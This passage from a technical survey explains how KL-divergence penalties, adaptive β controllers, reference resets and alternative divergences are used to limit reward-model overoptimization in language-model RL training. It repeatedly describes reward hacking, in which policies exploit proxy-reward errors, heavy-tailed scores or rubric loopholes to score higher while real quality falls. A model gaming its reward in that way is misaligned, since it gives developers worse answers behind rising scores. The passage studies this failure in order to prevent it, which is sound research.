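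Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to a loss that very different policies can minimize. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, one preferring response A to B and the other B to A, and the model can also give a response C that appears in neither. The loss is lowest when the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor relative to the reference. If the reference gives A and B equally often, a policy that splits its probability equally between them minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always gives C and splits the remainder equally between A and B. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data. Since these methods don't sample from the policy during training, the developer has to draw samples separately to find out how far the policy has moved.

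### How the budget grows with preference data

More comparisons should make a reward model trustworthy over a longer distance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much longer. In their model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL budget of K can then gain at most

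σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the square-root ceiling from the section on tilted optima. The part with M has a short proof:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
2. The gain is therefore at most the average of Z, where Z is the highest above-average reward among the compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if there is none. On average, at most 2pM compared responses suit the prompt.
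3. For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t · (reward − mean)) over those responses. Each term averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).
4. By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of that bound. The average of Z is therefore at most ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, and choosing the best t gives σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)).

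The two limits are equal when K = ln(1 + 2pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the available gain unused, and a larger one adds no gain that the data can support. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the budget in line with log(pM). The table gives ln(1 + 2pM) in nats.

| p | 10,000 comparisons | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 9.9 |
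| 0.0001 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

At p = 0.01, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds 2.3 nats to the budget and raises the ceiling on the gain by about a fifth, from 3.3σ to 3.9σ.

Choosing a row of the table is hard because there is no obvious way to measure p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another. It has to account for everything a real reward model has learned about responses that nobody compared, including what it learned in pretraining. In the theorem, such responses are worth nothing extra. The growth rate is more useful than the absolute number. If a team found that the gold reward peaked at 6 nats with 20,000 comparisons, the law gives about 8.3 nats as a value to try with 200,000.

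The theory also leaves a wide range for the right budget. Aouad and colleagues prove that some choice of comparisons achieves a gain of the same form, with ln(p√(2M)) instead of ln(1 + 2pM) and a smaller constant. They say the two bounds are within a factor of √2 of each other, which is true when M is extremely large. At p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, however, the logarithms are 1.5 and 7.6. The theorem also does not explain why quality falls. The proxy in its construction is the best possible estimate of the gold reward, so a larger budget is wasted but does no harm.

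The experiments support slow growth in peak gain. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the team trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, the team drew 8,192 responses from the reference. It then found the highest gold reward each proxy could reach with best-of-n and with the reweighting that approximates the tilted optimum. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

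A line in log M explained 99.0%, so log M and its square root fit that proxy almost equally well. With random errors in the labels, log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better. With clean labels, the square root fit the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin, explaining 97.0% to 98.9%. These fits concern how high the gold reward gets, not the KL at which it peaks, and the team didn't train any policies. The team added data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the results may not apply to collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

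### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

Setting a KL budget assumes that a policy close to its reference can't exploit the reward very much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption fails if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the budget.

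Such a policy can raise the reference's probability P of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The mean reward then rises by roughly c or more, because scores of at least t occur with probability c/t. The KL is about (c/t) · ln((c/t)/P). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks toward zero as t increases.

Suppose the reference scores above t with probability 1/t³, for any t of at least 1, and let c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of a score above t from one in a billion to 1%, which raises the mean reward by 15 at a KL of 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, the mean reward rises by the same 15 at a KL of 0.0024 nats, and the policy matches the reference 99.99% of the time. If the extreme scores are errors and the gold reward has a light tail, the gold reward barely changes. No value of β prevents this, because the penalized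 objective has no maximum.

By contrast, lowering β raises the gold reward when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Write the proxy as V + X, where V is the gold reward and X is the error. Then exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so the tilted optimum reweights V exactly as it would if the reward had no error, although the error uses up some of the KL budget. Kwa and colleagues prove that the gold reward rises without limit as β falls if V has no upper bound, provided the tails are light enough for the optimum to exist at every β.

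Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a chat model, but the results on random token strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in mean reward. That is strong evidence against an easy exploit of this kind in the larger model, though no search can cover every possible response, and other sources of reward may have heavier tails.

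If reward models have light tails, heavy tails can't explain the declines in the earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the response. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality but is noisy only for mediocre responses, those with a gold reward between −1 and 1. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses that the proxy overrates, so optimizing the proxy harder never reaches the excellent ones. The paper gives the limiting gold reward as 0, but the limit is 1, because selection still favors the better responses within the noisy group.

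### Limiting the reward or changing the penalty

The simplest defense against heavy tails is to cap the reward. The square-root ceiling then applies, with σ set to half the range. With a range of 10, the policy at 0.0024 nats could gain at most 0.35 instead of 15. But some real objectives have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid enormous losses if its reward were capped.

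Another option is to penalize the χ² divergence, which increases more sharply than KL when the policy makes rare responses much more common. KL averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The policy with a KL of 0.0024 nats has a χ² of about 10 million. For any reward with finite variance, the gain in standard deviations can't exceed √χ², so limiting χ² rules out Kwa and colleagues' construction.

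Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use χ² to guarantee a minimum gold reward. With both gains in standard deviations under the reference, and ρ again the correlation between the two rewards there, they prove that

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

This suggests penalizing √χ² with a coefficient of σ · √(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every gold reward that has the given correlation with the proxy and optimize for the worst one. Their guarantee is

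gold gain ≥ ρ · (proxy gain) − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For normally distributed rewards with ρ = 0.6, the tilted optimum at 0.1 nats has a proxy gain of 0.45. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.12, and Liu and colleagues' guarantees at least 0.15. If the two rewards are jointly normal, the actual gold gain is 0.27. Both guarantees reach zero when the proxy gain equals √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), which happens here at 0.42 nats. KL budgets in practice are often 10 or 20 times that, where neither formula guarantees any improvement for a policy of this kind.

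Experiments are a better guide to which penalty to use. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold reward. At the best coefficient for each penalty, the median gold reward was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the 0.27 spread across random seeds for KL. The low score without a penalty doesn't conflict with the early-stopping result, because that run continued well past its peak.

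For agents that act over many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on which distributions it compares. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the trained policy chose doses much like the reference's at each step, but small differences accumulated and left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by penalizing differences in the states the policy reached rather than in its actions. For a model that writes a single response, the two penalties are equivalent.

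In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and gives large probability ratios more weight as its order increases. The order-2 divergence is log(1 + χ²), which is 16 nats for the policy whose KL is 0.0024. They prove finite bounds on the reward gain even when rewards are heavy-tailed. In their experiments, higher orders kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did, but the researchers had deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed or open to attack, so the case for replacing KL is weaker on ordinary reward models.

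### Correcting the reward

A penalty limits how far a policy can follow a bad reward, while improving the reward moves the peak. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the rubric reward added up points for separate criteria, so a response could make up for missing an urgent referral by including easy advice. The team grouped the criteria so that a response earned credit for a group only if it met all of them, and added conditions that voided a group. This raised both the rubric score and the physicians' score, the latter from 26.0 to 36.8. The untrained model's physicians' score was still higher, at 54.1, so the new reward was better but far from safe to optimize indefinitely.

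In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead adjust the proxy during training to allow for its possible errors. They consider all rewards within a certain distance of the proxy and minimize the policy's worst regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy for the same reward. In practice, this adds a bonus that protects responses that the policy rarely gives but that have high proxy scores. Their objective has no explicit KL penalty. With their method, the gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more common robust method, which maximizes the worst possible reward, reached only 0.79, apparently because it was too pessimistic.

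### Finding the budget with a second judge

No formula gives the divergence budget in advance, so the developer has to find it for each task using a second measure of quality that training never optimizes. The easiest way is to split the comparison data in half, train a reward model on each half, and hold one out while training the policy against the other. The two scores usually agree early on. Later, the held-out score falls behind as the policy exploits errors specific to the model used in training. This comparison doesn't reveal errors that both models share, such as a preference for long answers that the labelers also had.

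A judge from a different model family shares fewer of these errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three leading models from different companies, for evaluation only, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. Because the panel applied the same rubric as the training reward, it could detect lenient grading but not flaws in the rubric itself. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a single model scored the same responses on both sets of criteria, and scores rose on one set and fell on the other. The second judge should therefore use some criteria that are absent from the reward, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

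With a second judge in place, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train with a weak penalty or none, saving checkpoints often, especially early in the run.
2. At each checkpoint, draw responses to held-out prompts. Record the proxy score, the second judge's score and the average KL per response, measured from the original reference.
3. Plot both scores against √KL. Both should begin as roughly straight lines, probably with different slopes.
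4. Find where the second score flattens or turns down while the proxy keeps rising, and take the KL just before that point as the budget.

The second judge's score will be noisy. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which can hide the difference in score between the checkpoint at the peak and one with half its KL. If several checkpoints are indistinguishable, the one with the lowest KL is the safest choice. Choosing a checkpoint by this score also favors those that scored high by chance, so the final estimate of quality should come from fresh prompts. The budget applies only to the reward model, training method and reference used in the experiment, and must be measured again if any of them changes.

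## Holding the divergence at a target with an adaptive coefficient

Training with a fixed β often misses the developer's KL budget. As noted earlier, Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same β but different random seeds end at quite different KL. Even a policy that reaches its optimum may miss the budget if the reward's spread isn't what the developer expected. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimum's KL is σ²/(2β²), so a σ 20% larger than expected raises the KL by 44%.

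To make their runs comparable, the team varied β during training to hold the KL near a target. Limiting the KL and penalizing it lead to the same policies, so the developer can choose the limit and let training adjust β to meet it.

### The controller and its speed

The controller compares the measured KL with the target after each batch and adjusts β:

e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2

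new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 8 nats and the KL is 8.8 nats, the error e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9.6 nats or more, β rises by the maximum of 2%. Ziegler's team called this a log-space proportional controller because each update changes log β roughly in proportion to the error.

At 2% per update, β takes about 35 updates to double and 116 to rise tenfold, and it falls about as fast. The team's style runs used 2 million episodes in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 updates if there is one per batch. A tenfold correction therefore takes about 6% of a run.

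The target was 8 nats for the task that used a sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy wrote 24 tokens each time, so this is 0.33 nats per token. The targets for the human-judged style tasks were 6 and 10 nats, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

### A run that overshoots its target

A simple model shows how the KL can overshoot its target. Suppose rewards under the reference are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let m be the policy's gain in mean reward, so its KL is m²/2. Each update raises m by 0.1 · (1 − βm), which is a gradient step on the penalized objective. The target is 8 nats, and β starts at 0.25, the value at which the optimal policy has that KL.

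| Update | KL (nats) | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 0.14 |
| 55 | 8.1 | 0.09 |
| 95 | 15.1 | 0.18 |
| 137 | 7.9 | 0.39 |
| 156 | 5.9 | 0.29 |

The KL is low at first only because training has just begun, but the controller lowers β anyway. By the time the KL reaches the target, β is about a third of its correct value, and the KL climbs to nearly twice the target before β rises enough to stop it. β then overshoots its correct value, though later swings are smaller. With β fixed at 0.25, the KL would have risen smoothly to 7.7 nats by update 156 without exceeding 8.

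A lower gain reduces the overshoot. Holding β fixed until the KL first comes within 20% of the target also reduces it, and in this model keeps the peak to about 9 nats.

### Library versions and their defaults

Several libraries replace the gain of 0.1 with n/H, where n is the number of steps since the last update and H is the horizon parameter. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* uses this form and also includes a second controller that keeps β fixed. The documentation for PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* describes the horizon as a scaling factor for how aggressively β changes.

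Hugging Face's *ppo_config.py*, an old configuration file for TRL, turned adaptive control on by default, with an initial β of 0.2, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. If n counts responses, a batch of 1,024 gives a gain of 0.102, almost the original value. A batch of 128 gives a gain of 0.0128, but β is updated eight times as often, so it still takes about 35,000 responses to double.

The same file set the length of a run to 20,000 steps. If the code counts those steps in the same unit as the horizon, β can rise by at most 49% or fall by at most 33% over the run, so a β that starts at 0.2 must end between 0.13 and 0.30. In that case, the controller can reach its target only if the initial coefficient was already about right.

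de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, used TRL's adaptive setting to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write in combinations of styles. They still searched over initial coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, and discarded any run whose final KL exceeded 20. In their experience, larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

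If a developer sets n to 1 per update instead of the number of responses, a horizon of 10,000 makes β practically fixed, because it takes about 35,000 updates to double. Published gains can also differ from the code. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which introduced the RL4LMs library, gives a gain that was generally 0.2, but the library's code fixes it at 0.1, which increases the doubling time from 18 updates to 35.

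### Faster rules and rules from constrained optimization

PPO's original adaptive penalty, which Lambert describes as a forerunner of the 2019 controller, doubles β when the KL exceeds 1.5 times the target, halves β when the KL is below the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise leaves β unchanged. A tenfold correction takes four updates, compared with 116 for the 2019 controller, but a single unrepresentative batch can double the penalty. The rule also controls a different divergence, the KL between the policies before and after an update. PyTorch's *KLPENPPOLoss* adapts β this way, with a default target of 0.01. A target of 0.01 nats for divergence from the reference would barely let the policy move.

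Constrained optimization gives another way to find β. For a KL budget K, the correct coefficient minimizes

g(β) = β · log Z + β · K

The dual function g of the budgeted problem has slope K − KL(π_β), where K is the budget, so a step downhill raises β when the optimum's divergence is above the budget and lowers β when the divergence is below it. In the four-response example with a budget of 0.38 nats, the optimum at β = 0.25 has a divergence of 3.81 nats. The slope there is −3.43, and g keeps falling until β reaches 1. A plain step can make β negative, so code usually updates log β instead, which gives an update much like the 2019 controller without the clip.

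Two algorithms from robotics and control, relative entropy policy search (REPS) and maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), choose their temperatures by minimizing a dual like this one on sampled data. Both limit divergence from the previous policy or its data rather than from a frozen reference. Soft actor–critic, a common algorithm for continuous control, uses a similar update to hold the policy's entropy at a target, which is equivalent to limiting its KL divergence from a uniform reference.

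These methods can solve for β before the policy moves. *Learning a Structured Neural Network Policy for a Hopping Task* (2017), on robot control, searches over the multiplier on a logarithmic scale until the new policy is within 0.5 nats of the old one. Keeping that limit fixed gave better convergence than adapting it. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) suggests computing a separate coefficient for each state from a shared limit, because one limit may suit all states even when no single coefficient does. For language models, the same method would give each prompt its own β. But these methods calculate β from the divergence of the ideal policy, and a trained policy may be far from that ideal. The 2019 controller instead uses the divergence that training produced.

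PID controllers, which are standard in engineering, respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied them to penalty multipliers in *Responsive safety in reinforcement learning by PID Lagrangian methods* (2020). *Pixelis* (2026), on visual reasoning, uses one for β:

new β = β · (1 + 0.30 · e + 0.05 · I + 0.10 · (change in e))

Here the error e is the KL minus a target of 0.15 nats per token, and I is the running sum of past errors, capped at ±5. The paper reports that this rule settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional one when the data shift.

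The accumulated term needs care, because multiplying β at every update already accumulates errors. If the KL stays at 0.20 for 20 updates, I reaches 1 and raises β by 5% per update, compared with 1.5% from the current error. Even if the KL then returns to its target of 0.15, β keeps rising by 5% per update, and it stops rising only after the KL has spent enough time below the target to cancel the sum. The rate-of-change term instead damps the swings by raising β while the KL is still climbing.

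### A coefficient for each preference pair

Direct preference optimization has no measured reward to trade against KL, but β still appears in its loss. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each pair of responses. The method estimates how strongly the policy would favor the preferred response if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. The estimate combines the logits of the policy and the reference, so it needs no extra training. If the preference gets steadily stronger as β falls, the method uses the smaller β for that pair. If the preference gets steadily stronger as β rises, it uses the larger β. Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

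If the estimate were exact for whole responses, this test would give a pair the smaller β whenever the policy favored the preferred response more strongly than the reference did, and the larger β whenever the policy favored it less strongly. A larger β also scales up the gradient of the loss, so pairs that the policy still ranks poorly count for more in training. Part of the benefit may therefore come from reweighting the data rather than from a better KL penalty.

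With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, ε-DPO won 46.4% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, against 40.3% for ordinary DPO. Without the correction, ε-DPO won 44.9%, less than the 47.2% for another method that updates the reference during training. On a separate dialogue dataset, that other method moved the policy further from the original model and performed worse than ε-DPO at the same KL. However, ε-DPO doesn't hold the divergence at a chosen level, so a developer who needs to stay within a limit still has to measure it.

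### Resetting the reference

Some recipes keep β fixed and update the reference instead. The ProRL method (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's running averages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this helps because, with a fixed reference, the accumulated KL eventually dominates the objective and training stalls.

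Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, used such resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA through eight successive runs, with β at 0.0001. They reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Extending the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop in programming scores, while a reset allowed further gains. The final model improved by an average of 14.7% on mathematics. Some stages also brought new data, a changed reward or more responses per prompt, and every reset cleared the optimizer's state, so the results don't isolate the effect of moving the reference.

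The k3 estimator may explain how a penalty with β = 0.0001 could dominate. If a sampled token is 22,000 times as likely under the reference as under the policy, its k3 is about 22,000, which adds 2.2 to the loss even at that coefficient. A few such tokens could outweigh the reward, whose normalized values are mostly around 1.

When the reference is reset between stages, the logged divergence doesn't show how far the policy has moved from the original model. Suppose rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a controller holds each stage at 2 nats from its own reference. Every stage then adds 2 to the mean reward. The divergence from the original model grows with the square of the total gain, so after one to five stages it is 2, 8, 18, 32 and 50 nats, while the logged value never exceeds 2. To limit divergence from the original model, developers have to keep that model and score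 samples against it at each checkpoint.

If each round is trained to its optimum, several rounds at the same β, resetting the reference after each, produce the same policy as one run with β divided by the number of rounds. But resets worked better than lowering β in the summarization experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which used a larger reward model as the gold reward. For a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the win rate against human summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed β matched that result, and a schedule that divided β by the round number helped but did not match it either.

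The proposed explanation is that long training within each stage leads to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. The penalty then keeps the policy near such a region, whereas a falling β with the original reference doesn't. Resets didn't help in every test. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed about equally (82.0% with resets and 82.5% without), and on a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with resets (49.2% against 52.8%).

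### What failure looks like in the logs

When the KL and β both rise and fall in long waves, with β peaking after the KL, the controller is changing β faster than the policy can respond. In the model run above, the KL peaked at update 95 and β at update 137. The usual remedy is a lower gain or a longer horizon.

A β that keeps falling suggests that the target is out of reach. If a checker gives only 0 or 1 and the reference is right 20% of the time, a policy that is always right, and keeps the reference's relative probabilities among right answers, has a KL of 1.61 nats. The reward gives this policy no reason to move further from the reference, so with a target of 6 nats, β shrinks by 2% per update. After 500 updates it is about 24,000 times smaller, and the penalty has almost no effect. If the policy later begins to drift, β needs about 510 updates to recover. A lower limit on β, such as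 the 0.001 in *Pixelis*, limits how far β can fall and therefore how long it takes to recover.

A numerical mismatch between the generation and training software can make β drift upward. If the mismatch alone adds 10 nats to the measured divergence of a long response, a controller with a target of 6 keeps raising β, even though no coefficient can bring the measurement down to the target.

Noise in the KL estimate matters most when the target is small. For a tilted optimum with normal rewards, the average log-ratio of n responses has a standard error of √(2 · KL/n). At 8 nats, that is 0.125 nats with 1,024 responses and 1 nat with 16. At 0.1 nats, 16 responses give a standard error of 0.11 nats, which is larger than the target itself. Most updates then hit the clip and move the coefficient 2% up or down, so the controller holds the median reading near the target instead of the mean. With the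 k3 estimator, occasional huge values pull the mean above the median, so the true KL settles above the target. Averaging readings over several batches reduces the noise, but the added delay makes oscillation more likely.

The KL can be exactly on target while the policy changes in ways unrelated to the reward, and this failure is the hardest to notice. The controller lowers β until the KL reaches the target, even if the added divergence comes from shifts in wording or length among equally good responses. A very small β is a warning, because near the optimum β equals the reward gained per additional nat of KL. A more direct check is to compare the policy's reward with the estimated frontier at the same KL.

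### Fixed coefficient, target or stopping rule

Lambert reports that most recipes now use a small fixed β or no KL term instead of an adaptive controller, and that TRL's developers deleted their controller when they rewrote the library. Besides the greater reliability of checked answers, one reason for the change is that penalties can slow learning. In *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, reward stopped rising with β = 0.001 but not with β = 0. A fixed β is also simpler, since it needs no target and no feedback loop that depends on an accurate KL.

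With a fixed β, nobody knows in advance how far the policy will diverge from its reference, since the divergence can change with the seed or reward model.

A fixed β makes sense when the reward's unit is stable and the developer can say how much extra reward would justify another nat of divergence. It also lets the divergence vary with how much reward there is to gain, so a policy that can gain little stays close to the reference.

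A KL target is better than a fixed β for comparing reward models, algorithms or seeds at equal divergence, and for runs in which the reward model changes partway through. The developer should start from a β found in a short trial, set limits on it, and check that the controller can adjust it fast enough to reach the target within the planned run. The policy can keep exploiting the reward at constant KL, so reaching the target doesn't mean training is finished.

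When a second judge is available and saving checkpoints takes few resources, a stopping rule may be enough, as OpenAI's 2022 experiments on early stopping suggest. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends stopping or returning to an earlier checkpoint when KL spikes and held-out scores fall at the same time. Requiring both signals avoids ending runs in which KL rises because the policy is still improving. A hard KL limit can be added for cases where the held-out questions miss the same flaws as the reward.

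## Setting the penalty to zero

Many recent recipes drop the KL penalty, which is different from making it very small. As β shrinks toward zero, the tilted optimum approaches one particular policy, but when β is zero, many policies can be optimal, and the details of training determine which one results.

### The limit of a shrinking penalty

Let M be the highest reward that any response to a prompt can earn, and call the responses that earn it the best set. Subtracting M from every reward leaves the tilted optimum unchanged:

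π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − M)/β)

As β goes to zero, the exponential stays at 1 for responses in the best set and goes to zero for all others. The limit is therefore the reference restricted to the best set, with its probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Dymetman calls this the filtered model, because one can sample from it by drawing from the reference and discarding every response outside the best set.

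The filtered model makes each best response 1/π_ref(best set) times as likely as the reference does, so its KL divergence is −log π_ref(best set). The KL of the tilted optimum rises toward this ceiling as β falls. In the four-response example, only the response worth 3 is in the best set, and the ceiling is ln 100 = 4.61 nats. If a checker instead passes the responses worth 1, 2 and 3 alike, the best set has a reference probability of 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.92 nats. The filtered model then gives the three correct responses 75%, 22.5% and 2.5% of the time, the same proportions as in the reference. Song and Zhu show that the tilted optimum also preserves the reference's proportions among responses with equal reward, at every reward level.

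With a pass/fail reward, β doesn't have to be very small for the optimum to be close to this limit. If the reference succeeds with probability A, the coefficient that gives the optimum a success rate of μ is

β = 1 / ( log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A) )

Dymetman recommends choosing a target success rate μ and calculating β from it, since a success rate is easier to interpret than β. A 90% target requires β = 0.23 when the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 when it succeeds half the time. A 99.9% target requires β = 0.11 when the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.048 when it succeeds once in a million attempts. At values of β such as 0.001, the ideal policy is almost identical to the filtered model on any prompt the reference can realistically solve, so lowering β further barely changes that policy.

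### What breaks the ties at exactly zero

At β = 0, every policy that gives only correct responses has the same score. With a small positive β, the filtered model scores highest among these policies, but only by a small margin. In the version of the example with three correct responses, at β = 0.001, it scores 0.0003 higher than a policy that always gives the most common correct response. An increase of 0.03 percentage points in success rate would outweigh that difference.

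Without the penalty, the result depends on the training algorithm. Suppose the policy has one adjustable logit per response, starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient of expected reward in very small steps. The logit of each correct response then rises at a rate proportional to that response's current probability, so the more common correct responses gain faster even though all correct responses earn the same reward.

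| Success rate reached | Share of correct responses: most common | Second | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the reference) | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 89% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 96% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

If this training continued forever, only the most common correct response would remain. The natural gradient starts from the same reference and maximizes the same reward, also with no penalty, but it approaches the filtered model instead. It measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters, and it raises the logits of all correct responses equally. Along the way, it passes through the tilted optima for smaller and smaller β.

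Real training also has sampling noise. A correct response that happens to appear more often in a batch is reinforced more, which can shift probability between responses that receive the same reward. Once every response in a prompt's group is correct, GRPO's advantages are all zero and that prompt stops changing the policy directly. The remaining variety may survive unless updates from other prompts remove it.

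### Rewards with no best response

The filtered model exists only if some response earns the highest possible reward. Dymetman also considers rewards that approach an upper bound without reaching it. For example, if the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, response n could have a reward of 1 − 1/n and a reference probability of 2⁻ⁿ. A policy that always gives response 100 then earns 0.99 at a KL divergence of 69 nats from the reference, while one that always gives response 1,000 earns 0.999 at 693 nats. As β falls, the optimal policy's mean reward approaches 1 and its KL divergence grows without limit. At β = 0 there is no optimal policy, because every response has a later one that scores higher.

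A limit on response length makes the set of possible responses finite, so at least one response must have the highest reward, but it may not be sensible. For example, if a reward model's score rises slightly with every added paragraph, the highest-scoring response is as long as the limit allows.

### When the model can't represent the filtered model

The limit describes the best policy among all possible distributions, but a network can represent only some of them. Dymetman argues that this makes a small β dangerous. For any two policies trained on a pass/fail reward, the difference in penalized score is

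(difference in success rate) − β · (difference in KL)

As β shrinks, even a slight advantage in success rate outweighs any difference in KL. One of Dymetman's examples has five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy succeeds 93% of the time and nearly matches the filtered model's proportions. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

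A language model can easily memorize one correct answer and give it almost every time. Matching the reference's proportions over all correct answers, while avoiding every wrong one, requires coordinating the probabilities at every token, and some models can't do it. When a model can't match the filtered model, the policies with the highest success rates tend to concentrate on a few answers, and a small β favors those policies. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee.

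A toy experiment illustrates the argument, using the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine sequences, and the reference passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token can't depend directly on the first. Dymetman computed the gradients exactly and trained the policy at a range of coefficients. The policy's entropy fell from about 3.1 nats near the reference to 0.04 at the smallest β, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

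| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Dymetman points out that other bigram policies are much closer to the filtered model. But the closest, measured by KL from the filtered model to the policy, passes only 39% of the time, so a developer who needs correct answers would be unlikely to choose it.

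The bigram restriction also explains only part of the collapse, the drop from nine sequences to three. A bigram policy that always passes can produce at most three different sequences, because each middle token must determine both of its neighbors. One such policy picks the first token at random and copies it twice. If it picks 0, 1 and 2 in proportion to the reference's probabilities for 000, 111 and 222, its KL is lower than that of a policy that always gives 000, so it scores higher at every positive β. The drop from three sequences to one must therefore come from gradient ascent, which either got stuck or had not finished.

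Another of Dymetman's results supports this reading. When the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, training from the reference at a small β still led to collapse. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, which is a reason to lower β in stages. But the experiment is tiny and uses only a pass/fail reward. A language model can represent far more distributions than a bigram model, but its gradients are noisy and its training is much shorter relative to the number of possible responses.

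### Recipes without a penalty

Training without a penalty predates the recent focus on checkable answers. In 2022, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* set β to zero in all its reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty, even though the reward was a learned model. In those tests, the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given KL.

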